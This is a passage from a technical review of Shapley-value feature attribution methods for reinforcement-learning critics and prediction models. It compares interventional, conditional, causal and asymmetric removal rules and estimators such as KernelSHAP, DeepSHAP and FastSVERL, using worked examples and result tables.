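A second experiment shows that someone could exploit the problem. The researchers trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's recorded sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. The interventional attribution of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional attributions were similar for both networks, because other features still carried information about sex.

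They also divided a model's accuracy among its features. In data on abalone, a shellfish whose weights and lengths are closely related, interventional sampling gave one feature a large negative share, as if the model would be more accurate without it. The conditional shares were positive. To predict drug use from ten yes-or-no features, they trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features, and the resulting shares agreed with the conditional ones.

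With ten binary features, it is possible to average over the people who match. For richer data, Frye and colleagues propose two methods. The first trains a generative model to produce plausible values for the missing features. The second trains a masked network to predict the model's output directly, the approach that Beechey and Şimşek later adapted for agents. The table gives the mean squared difference between the model's full output and each method's estimate from a coalition:

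| Data | Interventional sampling | Generative model | Masked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

For drug use, averaging over matching people gives 0.0436, so the masked network is nearly perfect there. The comparison with interventional sampling is less informative, because the conditional mean minimises this error by definition and interventional sampling isn't designed to estimate that mean.

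The masked network also needed about a tenth as many evaluations of the original model. But each new model needs its own masked network, while one generative model can work for every model trained on the same data. In reinforcement learning, the generative model has this advantage only while the policy stays the same. A new policy visits different states, so both methods need retraining or updating.

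### Discarding the impossible states

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. In its simplest form, it draws the missing features as interventional sampling does, then discards any combination outside a chosen region Z:

$$v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_C, S_{\bar C}) \,\big|\, (s_C, S_{\bar C}) \in Z\bigr]$$

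Z could contain all states whose probability exceeds a cut-off, or all states that a trained classifier recognises as realistic. Z must include the state being explained and, for every coalition, some of the combinations.

Ignoring everything outside Z guarantees that if two critics differ by at most δ within Z, the worth of each coalition differs by at most δ, so each attribution differs by at most 2δ, however much the critics differ elsewhere. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that their rule samples from a distribution as close as possible to the interventional one, among rules that average the model's output and ignore everything outside Z.

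They tested ManifoldShap on a model whose output equals the first of two features with a correlation of 0.85. They then altered the model outside a region containing about 99.9% of the data, so that the second feature had a strong effect there. Both versions had a test error of zero. For the original model, the second feature ranked above the first in 0% of cases under interventional sampling, 4% under ManifoldShap, and more than 30% under the conditional rule. After the change, this share rose to more than 50% under interventional sampling and about 10% under ManifoldShap.

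They also built classifiers for criminal justice and crime data. On realistic inputs the classifiers used only race, and on other inputs they used only two invented columns that were correlated with race. Interventional sampling and the conditional rule both ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an invented column first.

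The price is that the attributions depend on Z. Suppose that our two features usually match but not always: (0,0) and (1,1) each occur 45% of the time, and (1,0) and (0,1) each occur 5% of the time. The critic's estimate is 10 times the first feature. The attributions at (1,1) are:

| Rule | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| interventional | 5 | 0 |
| conditional | 3 | 2 |
| ManifoldShap, states above 4% | 5 | 0 |
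| ManifoldShap, states above 6% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With the lower cut-off, Z contains all four states. With the higher one, it contains only the matching pairs, so each feature determines the other. This small increase in the cut-off moves half of the first feature's credit to a feature that the critic doesn't use.

Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method departs further from interventional attributions when the manifold is sparse or has fewer dimensions than the feature space, as in the pendulum example. If the pendulum's angle varies continuously, a cosine from one moment and a sine from another have essentially no chance of landing exactly on the circle, so Z has to be a band around it. Suppose all angles are equally likely, the pendulum is at 45 degrees, only its cosine is known, and the band allows cosine² + sine² to differ from 1 by at most 0.01. Then only about 1.3% of the draws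 are usable, and their sines are close to +0.71 or −0.71, the two values that the conditional rule would average over.

Taufiq and colleagues measure error as distance from the unaltered model's interventional attributions, while Frye and colleagues' table of errors reports distance from the model's full output, which favours the conditional mean. Each group's measure favours the kind of attribution that group prefers, so these scores can't show which rule is better.

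## Should missing features be filled in by conditional or interventional expectations?

Interventional expectations credit a feature only for its effect on the critic's output, while conditional expectations also credit it for the information it carries about other features. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about which is right.

In a simple example, a vehicle observes its fuel level and a warning light, which is on exactly when the fuel is low. The tank is full half the time and low the other half. The vehicle drives on if the tank is full, for a return of 10, and refuels first if it is low, for a return of 4. The critic uses only the light to estimate the return, and both of its estimates are correct.

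When the tank is low, the estimate is 3 below the baseline of 7. As in the earlier example with two matching features, the interventional rule attributes the whole difference to the light, while the conditional rule splits it equally, giving each feature −1.5.

### The case for interventional expectations

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined the worth of a coalition as a conditional expectation, but their software approximated it with an interventional one. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the interventional expectation is the right quantity, and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

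Their argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x). Someone who sees the warning light come on learns that the tank is low, but someone who switches the light on learns nothing about the tank. Janzing and colleagues also distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs that someone plugs into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but one can change an input and leave the object alone. Setting some inputs doesn't affect the others, so the others keep their usual joint distribution:

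$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V \mid do(S_C = s_C)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_C, S_{\bar C})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional rule. It requires no knowledge of how fuel levels affect warning lights, because it uses only the causal relation between the critic's inputs and output.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that conditional attributions credit features the model never uses. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements. The model used only three, yet the conditional rule gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude that a model was sensitive to a feature its developers deliberately excluded.

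This doesn't contradict the nullity axiom, because under the conditional rule the fuel level changes the worth of some coalitions. Sundararajan and Najmi want a stronger axiom, called Dummy, which gives a feature zero whenever the model's output doesn't depend on it. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker version that requires zero only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data depends on the feature. The conditional rule satisfies that version. Choosing between the two versions is therefore much the same as choosing between the two rules, so neither version can settle which rule to use.

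Another of their examples shows that conditional attributions can look strange. A model computes 100x + y, and the data contain (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) equally often. When x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 but lowers y's attribution from about +16 to −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so knowing that y = 0 implies a high output. The attribution correctly describes the information y gives about the output, but it would mislead anyone who read it as the effect of changing y.

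Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that conditional attributions violate linearity, but this is wrong. In their example, one model computes y² and another computes x. At the state (5,5), which is extremely rare, y gets 22.5 for the first model and 0 for the second, but 13.25 for their sum. The discrepancy arises because these figures treat y as the only player in the first game and x as the only player in the second. If both features are players in every game, y gets 11.25 for the first model and 2 for the second, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires.

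Janzing and colleagues tested the two rules on linear models, some with simulated data and some with smartphone sensor data. They defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which for a linear model is the interventional Shapley value. The interventional attributions were closer to this value, but the comparison only measures how far conditional attributions differ from interventional ones and gives no independent reason to prefer either rule.

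Janzing and colleagues also defend averaging over inputs against Sundararajan and Najmi, who prefer a single reference input. Suppose a model adds two independent features and both equal 2, but one is usually 2 and the other is usually 1. Averaging gives more credit to the feature that is usually 1. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, because the model treats both features alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that an unusual value contributes more to an unusual output, which seems right if the aim is to explain a difference from the average.

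### The case for conditional expectations

Frye and colleagues argue that attributions should reflect the information in each feature, because the formula inside a model can be arbitrary. For example, our critic could use the fuel level instead of the light and return the same estimates. The two features would swap interventional attributions, while their conditional attributions would stay at −1.5 each.

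They add that when a classifier is perfectly accurate, conditional attributions describe how the features relate to the true outcomes. The same holds for a critic. If its estimates are exact, a coalition's worth is the expected return given the known features, so every exact critic gets the same attributions. These attributions are useful for studying the task and the agent's policy, but much less useful for debugging the network, because they don't depend on how it reaches its estimates.

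One of Beechey and colleagues' two reasons for using the conditional rule with agents is that nobody can interpret a model's response to a state that can't exist. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between features and inputs partly answers this. A vehicle in working order never has a full tank and a lit warning light at the same time, but a faulty light would send the critic that combination, and an engineer may need to know how the critic responds. However, that response may have little to do with how the critic arrived at its estimate for an ordinary state.

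Their other reason is that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so features that a model truly ignores are rare "except in contrived examples". They don't test this. Even if it is true, it doesn't remove the objection, because the same problem arises when a critic almost ignores an input. Suppose the critic gives 99% of its weight to the light and 1% to the fuel level:

$$V = 10 - 5.94 \cdot \text{light} - 0.06 \cdot \text{low fuel}$$

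where each feature is 1 or 0. The interventional attributions are −2.97 for the light and −0.03 for the fuel level. The conditional attributions are still −1.5 each. Whether a 1% weight should earn half the credit is the same question as whether a zero weight should.

### True to the model or true to the data?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the choice depends on the application. It describes interventional attributions as true to the model and conditional attributions as true to the data.

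They first show the difference with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional attribution was zero. When they included it as a player under the conditional rule, it received credit because it is correlated with the inputs, and the other features received less. They suggest this could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could too.

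One study trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, as an example of an application where the model matters. For each applicant, it ranked the features by conditional and by interventional attribution, set up to ten of them to their average values in each order, and recorded the change in predicted risk. The interventional ranking reduced the risk much more than the conditional one. This had to happen because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model changes the log odds by exactly the interventional attribution. The test assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing any others. If income and debt move together, the predicted improvement may never occur.

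In their other experiment, on scientific discovery, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by their average absolute conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional attribution, because the conditional rule gave some credit to relevant genes that the model had dropped.

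Chen and colleagues found another way to get this result. They used an elastic net, a linear model whose training spreads weight across correlated features. Its interventional attributions recovered the relevant genes about as well as conditional attributions of the Lasso. Training the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional attributions took six hours. This suggests that when the goal is to learn about the data, changing the model can be as effective as changing the removal rule. Changing the model doesn't help someone who has to explain a critic already in use.

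Neural networks can behave erratically outside the data, which makes interventional attributions unreliable for them. All these models were linear, so they could not show this problem. The advice to choose by application is sensible, but the loan experiment probably makes the interventional rule look safer than it would be for a deep critic.

### Objections to both rules

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional expectations a catch-22. They object to interventional expectations by citing Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but have SHAP explanations that make them look fair, because they behave differently on inputs that combine feature values from different cases. Kumar and colleagues object to conditional expectations because they are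 difficult to estimate and because the attributions depend on which features count as players.

Suppose the critic returns 10 if the agent holds a key and stands at a door, and 0 otherwise. Each condition is true half the time, independently of the other. When both are true, each feature has a Shapley value of 3.75. Now suppose the state also includes the number of keys the agent holds, which the critic's output doesn't depend on. This number is always 0 or 1, so it duplicates the feature for holding a key.

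| Rule | At the door | Holds a key | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| either rule, without the duplicate | 3.75 | 3.75 | – |
| interventional, with the duplicate | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 |
| conditional, with the duplicate | 4.17 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Under the conditional rule, the duplicate takes credit from the original, as expected. But the two key features together now get 3.33, less than the single one did, and the door gets more. This is because the key's information now arrives earlier, on average, in the joining orders, when the agent's position is less likely to be known. The door's information therefore arrives later, when it adds more.

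Duplicated features are common in reinforcement learning. An object that stays still appears in the same place in every stacked frame, and many simulators report both a position and a distance computed from it. One remedy is to treat duplicated features as a single player, but this requires deciding how similar two features must be to be grouped.

Chen and colleagues disagree that these problems make Shapley values unsuitable for explaining models. They suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two rules give the same result. For a pendulum, one could replace the cosine and sine with the angle. This removes the impossible combinations, but the angle and speed may still be correlated, because the policy influences which speeds occur at which angles.

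### What is an intervention on an agent?

Janzing and colleagues could treat an intervention as a change to the model's inputs because a prediction model has little else to change. With a reinforcement learning agent, an intervention could change the critic's input, a variable in the environment, or the policy.

Suppose the vehicle's tank is low and the light is on. Overwriting the light's value in the critic's input would raise the estimate from 4 to 10, but the vehicle would still refuel and its return would still be 4.

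Alternatively, someone could fill the tank. The light would go out, the estimate would rise to 10, and this time the return would also be 10. But even a realistic intervention on the environment can produce a wrong estimate. If someone disconnects the light and the policy, like the critic, relies on it, the vehicle will drive on and run out of fuel, for a return of, say, −5. The critic will still predict 10, because a dark light always meant a full tank in its training data.

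Finally, one can change the policy by hiding features from it, as in the outcome game. A vehicle that sees neither feature refuels half the time under SVERL's averaged policy. Its expected return with a low tank is (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5, compared with 4 when it sees both.

| What changes | Quantity explained | Attribution of fuel level | Attribution of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| the critic's input | value estimate | 0 | −3 |
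| the environment, with dependent features following | value estimate | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| the policy's information | return | +2.25 | +2.25 |

An interventional expectation involves changes only to the critic's input. It does not show what would happen if someone changed the environment, although its name might suggest that it does.

The outcome game also needs a rule for missing features, so the same dispute applies to it. The +2.25 values come from the conditional rule. If the policy uses only the light, interventional sampling gives the light +4.5 and the fuel level 0. Beechey and colleagues allow either rule for this game but use the conditional one.

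### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use interventions on the real-world variables. The worth of a coalition is

$$v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)\bigr]$$

This looks like Janzing and colleagues' formula, but the missing features now respond to the intervention. For example, setting the fuel level to low turns the light on, but turning the light on doesn't change the fuel level.

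Heskes and colleagues split the change in worth when a feature joins a coalition into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the estimate when the feature takes its actual value and the missing features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when the distribution of the missing features shifts in response. In the example, the fuel level has no direct effect because the critic ignores it, so its −1.5 comes entirely from the indirect effect through the light. Interventional attributions include only direct effects.

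Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in 2019, keep the conditional rule but average only over the joining orders in which known causes come before their effects. If the fuel level must join before the light, it gets credit for everything it reveals about the light. These values satisfy every Shapley axiom except symmetry.

The four rules give the following attributions when the tank is low, for our critic and for one that uses only the fuel level.

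| Rule | Critic uses the light: fuel level, light | Critic uses the fuel level: fuel level, light |
|---|---|---|
| interventional | 0, −3 | −3, 0 |
| conditional | −1.5, −1.5 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| causal | −1.5, −1.5 | −3, 0 |
| asymmetric | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |

The causal rule distinguishes the two critics because turning the light on can't empty the tank. The asymmetric rule gives all the credit to the fuel level in both cases, so it can't show which feature the critic uses.

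Heskes and colleagues compared the rules on a model that uses only one of two correlated features, under four causal structures with the same data distribution. The conditional and interventional rules each gave the same attributions for all four structures, because neither depends on the causal structure. Causal attributions credited the unused feature if it influenced the used one, but not if the used feature influenced it or the two only shared a common cause.

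Heskes and colleagues also trained a model of bicycle hire and explained its predictions for one day in October 2012 and one in December 2012. On both days the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Interventional attributions explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mostly by temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December in that city. Asymmetric attributions gave most of the credit to the season. Causal attributions divided it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find this division the most natural, but they didn't test it with users.

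Asymmetric values can also change abruptly. Suppose a critic returns 1 if exactly one of two independent switches is on, and 0 otherwise. When it returns 1, each switch gets 0.25. If we declare that the first switch comes before the second, even though neither influences the other, the asymmetric attributions become 0 and 0.5, while the causal attributions stay at 0.25 each. Kumar and colleagues also consider asymmetric values' sensitivity to assumed causal knowledge a significant limitation.

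### Causes and effects among state features

Asymmetric attributions are helpful for tracing how a situation developed across stacked frames, since earlier frames show causes of what later frames show. The most recent frame corresponds to the warning light and an older one to the fuel level. The attributions measure how the expected estimate changed as each frame became known, but they don't show which frame the critic relies on. If little changes between frames, the oldest frame gets nearly all the credit, even if the critic uses only the newest.

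Causal attributions require more care here because the frames in the critic's input are stored copies of past observations. Editing an old frame in memory doesn't change a newer one. For the newer frame to change, one has to imagine a different past and run the environment and the agent forward from it. The effect of the old frame then depends partly on what the policy would have done between the two frames.

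Features from a single moment often don't cause one another. For example, a vehicle's current position and speed both result from its earlier state and actions. Under Heskes and colleagues' method, setting one of two features that have only common causes leaves the other unchanged, so causal attributions for such features are the same as interventional ones and also rely on feature combinations that may never occur. Other features can't be intervened on separately. For example, nobody can set the cosine of a pendulum's angle to an arbitrary value while keeping its sine fixed.

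### Explaining a robot that moves a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares causal and interventional attributions for a real robot arm. It explains the actor, which chooses the movements, so the study concerns behaviour rather than value estimates.

The arm had to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. The agent observed three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Three of its four outputs moved the joints, and the fourth opened or closed the gripper. Remman and colleagues trained it in two simulators, then ran 15 test episodes on the real arm. They chose three moments to explain, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever, and used the other episodes as background data.

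For the causal attributions, they assumed the following order, in which each group can influence the groups after it:

1. the target angle
2. the joint angles
3. the gripper opening and the distances to the lever
4. the lever's current angle

The interventional method generally gave more credit to the distances, and the causal method gave more to the joint angles. While the arm was pulling, the interventional method gave the distances more than half of the total absolute attribution for three of the four outputs. Both methods gave the target angle similar attributions, which is reasonable because that angle doesn't influence the other features.

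The methods disagreed most when the arm grasped the lever. The interventional method ranked the lever's angle as the most important feature, while the causal method ranked it as the least important. Remman and colleagues call this result curious, since controlling the arm requires knowing where the lever is. They suggest that the causal method moved some of the lever's credit to features earlier in the order.

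They conclude that causal knowledge can make explanations agree better with human intuition, and they argue that joint angles should matter because the agent controls them. But they judged the explanations by their own intuition, at three moments, with no users and no known correct answer. One would also expect the assumed causal order to shift credit towards the joint angles, because the method credits causes for their effects on other features, so the shift is weak evidence that the actor relies on the joint angles.

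The assumed order may be wrong for part of the task. Before the arm holds the lever, the lever's angle affects the joints, because the policy steers the arm towards the lever, but the joints can't affect the lever. Once the arm holds the lever, moving the joints changes the lever's angle, so a single order can't represent both phases. This problem is likely to arise whenever an agent both responds to an object and acts on it.

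The software also required the target angle to have a place in the order, although that angle is independent of everything else, and it forced the joint angles to influence the gripper opening. Remman and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

### Which rule answers which question?

Recent papers on ordinary prediction models still disagree. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional rule as standard and doesn't consider the alternative. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy and compares both rules in a fairness test on US census data.

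Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is specific.

| Question | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Does the critic use this input? | interventional |
| What does this feature reveal about the estimate? | conditional |
| How would the estimate change if this part of the environment were different? | causal |
| How did the expected estimate change as events unfolded? | asymmetric, in order of time |
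| How much return does the agent gain by observing this feature? | either rule, in the outcome game |

Suppose the critic must not use the fuel level. If it doesn't, the fuel level's interventional attribution is zero in every state. But a zero in one state is weak evidence, because a linear critic that does use the fuel level also gives it zero attribution whenever the level is exactly average. A simpler test is to change the fuel level in many recorded states and check whether the value estimate ever changes. Some of the altered states may be impossible, but that does no harm here, since any change in the estimate proves that the critic uses the fuel level.

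Our critic would pass the test, even though the light gives it all the information that the fuel level would have. The conditional attribution of −1.5 reveals this connection, but it does not prove that the critic is using the light as a substitute for the fuel level. Any feature correlated with the estimate can get conditional credit, as body mass index did in the mortality model. If the developer wanted to keep all information about fuel out of the estimate, they would also have to remove the light from the critic's inputs.

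## How are the attributions computed when there are many features?

Computing an exact attribution requires the worth of every coalition, and n features form 2^n coalitions. Under the conditional rule, each worth is an average over matching states, so explaining one state can take about 2^n × |S| calculations, where |S| is the number of states. Beechey and Şimşek test their methods on several sizes of Mastermind, in which the agent guesses a hidden code and gets clues after each guess.

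| Features | States | Coalitions | Calculations per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53 | 256 | about 14,000 |
| 15 | over 100,000 | 32,768 | over 3 billion |
| 36 | at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 69 billion | about 2 × 10²² |

They regard the 15-feature version as the practical limit for exact calculation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast for every game. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) analyses how the difficulty varies with the type of model and the removal rule.

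One approach is to reduce the number of features. Qian and colleagues compress four stacked Atari frames, or 28,224 pixel values, into 16 learned features before computing attributions. But to interpret the attributions, someone then has to work out what the learned features represent.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 methods. It separates the task of estimating a coalition's worth from the task of combining the worths without evaluating every coalition. The removal rule matters mainly for the first task. Interventional worths are easy to estimate without bias by averaging over randomly chosen recorded states. Conditional worths usually have to be learned, and none of the nine conditional methods in the comparison is unbiased.

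### Sampling the joining orders

Permutation sampling adds the features one at a time in a random order and records how much the estimate changes at each step. A feature's attribution is the average change from adding it, taken over the sampled orders. The changes within each order add up to V(s) minus the baseline, so the attributions satisfy the efficiency axiom even after a single order.

The earlier critic returns 10 if the agent holds a key and stands at a door, and 0 otherwise. When both are true, the first feature added gets 2.5 and the second gets 5, so the correct attribution is the average, 3.75 each. An estimate from a single order is always off by 1.25, and the average over k random orders has a standard error of 1.25/√k. The standard error is 0.125 after 100 orders, and halving it requires 400 orders in total.

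Pairing each order with its reverse eliminates the error in this example, because each feature joins first in one order and second in the other. It also gives exact results for any game in which features interact only in pairs. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) presents methods for selecting sets of orders that cover the possibilities more evenly than random draws do.

Permutation sampling works with any removal rule. Its early uses for explaining models filled in missing features interventionally.

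### Shapley values as a regression

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced KernelSHAP, which relies on the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. The regression predicts a coalition's worth as the baseline plus a fixed amount for each member:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{C} w(C)\Bigl[v(C)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad w(C)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

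The sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and full ones, and the attributions must add up to v(F) − v(∅). The weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With eight features, a coalition of one feature has 20 times the weight of a coalition of four.

In Shapley's glove game, which has three players, the six remaining coalitions all have the same weight. The best fit gives 2/3 to the owner of the left glove and 1/6 to each of the others, the same shares as averaging over joining orders. Any other shares that add up to 1 would fit worse, but even the best fit is poor. It predicts a worth of 2/3 for the left glove alone, which is worth nothing, and its mean squared error over the six coalitions is 0.11.

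KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their weights and solves for all the attributions at once. *Adalina* (2026) gives a bound on how many samples an unbiased version of the method requires. With 36 features and every coalition's worth between −1 and 1, about 380,000 samples are enough to keep the total (Euclidean) error of the attributions below 0.1 with 95% probability. An exact answer requires evaluating 69 billion coalitions.

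*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) replaces the linear fit with a tree-based model of the coalitions' worths. With enough samples, the estimator's error can be several orders of magnitude lower than that of Leverage SHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP, but this depends on how well the trees fit the game.

The regression takes the worths as given, so it does not determine the removal rule. The SHAP package fills in missing features interventionally, while *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, uses the same regression with conditional expectations. Someone who reports "KernelSHAP values" without naming the software or the removal rule omits the most important choice.

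### Shortcuts for particular kinds of critic

DeepSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, is for neural networks. It compares the current state with a reference state and works backwards through the network. For each unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, then multiplies these ratios along the paths back to each feature. This takes one backward pass per reference state, and averaging over many reference states approximates the interventional attributions.

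The approximation treats the network as linear between the two states, and more computing does not remove the resulting error. Suppose a critic computes

$$V = 10\max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

and we compare the state (1,1) with the reference (0,0). Neither feature alone raises the estimate above 0, and both together raise it to 10, so each has a Shapley value of 5. DeepSHAP instead divides the 10 according to how much each feature adds inside the brackets, which is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The attributions are 6.67 and 3.33. They add up correctly, so the efficiency axiom gives no warning.

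DeepSHAP can't apply the conditional rule because it doesn't model which feature values occur together. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's exact attributions, but it also uses the interventional rule.

RKHS-SHAP, which Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, developed, supports both rules but only for kernel models. These models make predictions by measuring how similar an input is to each stored example. If the similarity is a product of one factor per feature, the known and missing features separate:

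$$v_s(C)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,k_C(s,x_j)\sum_m w_m\,k_{\bar C}(x_m,x_j)$$

Here α_j is the model's coefficient for stored state x_j, k_C is the similarity on the features in C, and w_m is the weight of recorded state x_m as a source of missing values. Equal weights give the interventional rule. For the conditional rule, the weights come from a regression and are generally larger for recorded states whose known features resemble those of s.

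This replaces the averaging over states, but Chau and colleagues still use KernelSHAP's regression for the sum over coalitions. Their run-time test showed a large speed-up over methods that sample missing values. However, the data had only two features, and therefore four coalitions, so the test doesn't show how run time grows with the number of features. The conditional version also has to invert a matrix with a row for every recorded state, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states unless one approximates the inverse.

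Two later methods avoid sampling coalitions. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) computes all n attributions exactly in time proportional to n². But it uses its own removal rule, which sets a missing feature's similarity factor to 1, as if that feature matched every stored state perfectly. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes nearly exact values for the interventional rule.

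Most critics are deep networks, so none of these kernel methods applies to them directly. Using these methods would require building the critic as a kernel model from the start, as Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) do in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

### FastSVERL

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP compute the attributions from scratch for every state. FastSVERL (Beechey and Şimşek, NeurIPS 2025) instead trains two networks that can be used, with a final correction, to compute the attributions for any state the agent visits.

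The first is the masked network from the earlier section on removal, which estimates the worth of any coalition under the conditional rule. Even a perfect network normally has a training loss above zero, because the lowest possible loss is the average variance of the value estimates among states that look the same once masked. In the four-square gridworld, where V is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper, the variance is 0.25 when y is hidden and 0 when it is visible. If all four coalitions are equally likely in training, a perfect network has a loss of 0.125.

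The loss exceeds this minimum by exactly the network's mean squared error. In a large task nobody knows the minimum, so a loss of 0.3 could come from a perfect network or a bad one. In theory, the mask can be any value that the feature never takes, but Beechey and Şimşek found that very large values made training unstable, so they used values close to the real range.

The second network takes a state and outputs the attributions of all n features at once. Its loss is KernelSHAP's regression, averaged over states:

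$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s}\,\mathbb E_{C}\Bigl[\hat v_s(C)-\hat v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s;\theta)\Bigr]^2$$

Coalitions are sampled with KernelSHAP's weights, and the masked network provides their worths, so training needs no examples of correct attributions. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) introduced this idea in *FastSHAP* for ordinary prediction models.

The network's outputs need not add up to V(s) − v(∅), so FastSVERL divides any shortfall or excess equally among the features. In the glove game, a regression that doesn't require the shares to add up gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which total 0.8 instead of 1. Adding a third of the missing 0.2 to each gives the exact answer of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. This correction always gives the exact Shapley values if the network has learned the regression's exact solution, because the regression weights treat all features alike.

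Jethani and colleagues proved that when the network is imperfect, the correction brings the attributions as a whole closer to the true ones. It can still make a single attribution worse. For example, if the network correctly assigns zero to an irrelevant feature, the correction will give that feature some credit.

In Jethani and colleagues' tests on three datasets with between 12 and 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per case to match a single pass through the trained network. Whether training a network saves computation overall depends on how many states one wants to explain. FastSVERL's second network took about 600,000 training updates or more on the larger Mastermind games. Even at one coalition per update, that is equivalent to sampling 2,000 coalitions in each of 300 states. Beechey and Şimşek did not run sampling methods for comparison, so nobody knows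 how many of an agent's states must be explained before training takes less computation than sampling.

### How well FastSVERL works

Beechey and Şimşek could check their results against exact values because the domain had only 8 features and 53 states. They focused on outcome explanations, which also require the return of a less informed agent for every combination of state and feature coalition. Learning each return separately would mean solving 13,568 problems, so they trained one network to cover them all. The mean squared errors of this network, the network for action probabilities and the network for attributions all fell below 0.01.

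An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1. Returns in this game range from −2 to 1, so the deviation is small compared with the range but could be larger than a minor feature's attribution. Networks trained on another network's output were less accurate than those trained on exact values. The value-estimate networks also reached low errors in this game and in the 15-feature game.

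A second test used Hypercube, a gridworld with n dimensions and side length l, which has n features and lⁿ states. Beechey and Şimşek counted the training updates needed to reach a loss of 0.01. With the number of features fixed, the count grew roughly as a power of the number of states. With the number of states fixed, adding features made little difference. This is encouraging, but adding a feature normally adds states too. In a Hypercube with side length 5, each new dimension multiplies the number of states by five.

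The largest tests used Mastermind with 24 to 36 features. The main results concern behaviour explanations, but the appendix also gives results for value estimates, averaged over 10 runs:

| Features | States (at least) | Updates, masked network | Updates, attribution network | Final loss, attribution network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.08 million | 0.60 million | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.07 million | 0.59 million | 0.18 |
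| 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 0.99 million | 0.92 million | 0.17 |

Training converged reliably, and the number of updates hardly depended on the size of the state space. But exact values can't be computed at this scale, so the test shows only convergence, not accuracy. The final losses don't establish accuracy either, because correct attributions give a loss of zero only if each feature adds the same amount to every coalition it joins. In the glove game, for example, the correct shares leave an error of 0.11. Beechey and Şimşek nevertheless take convergence to zero as a sign that the attribution network correctly explains the masked network's output.

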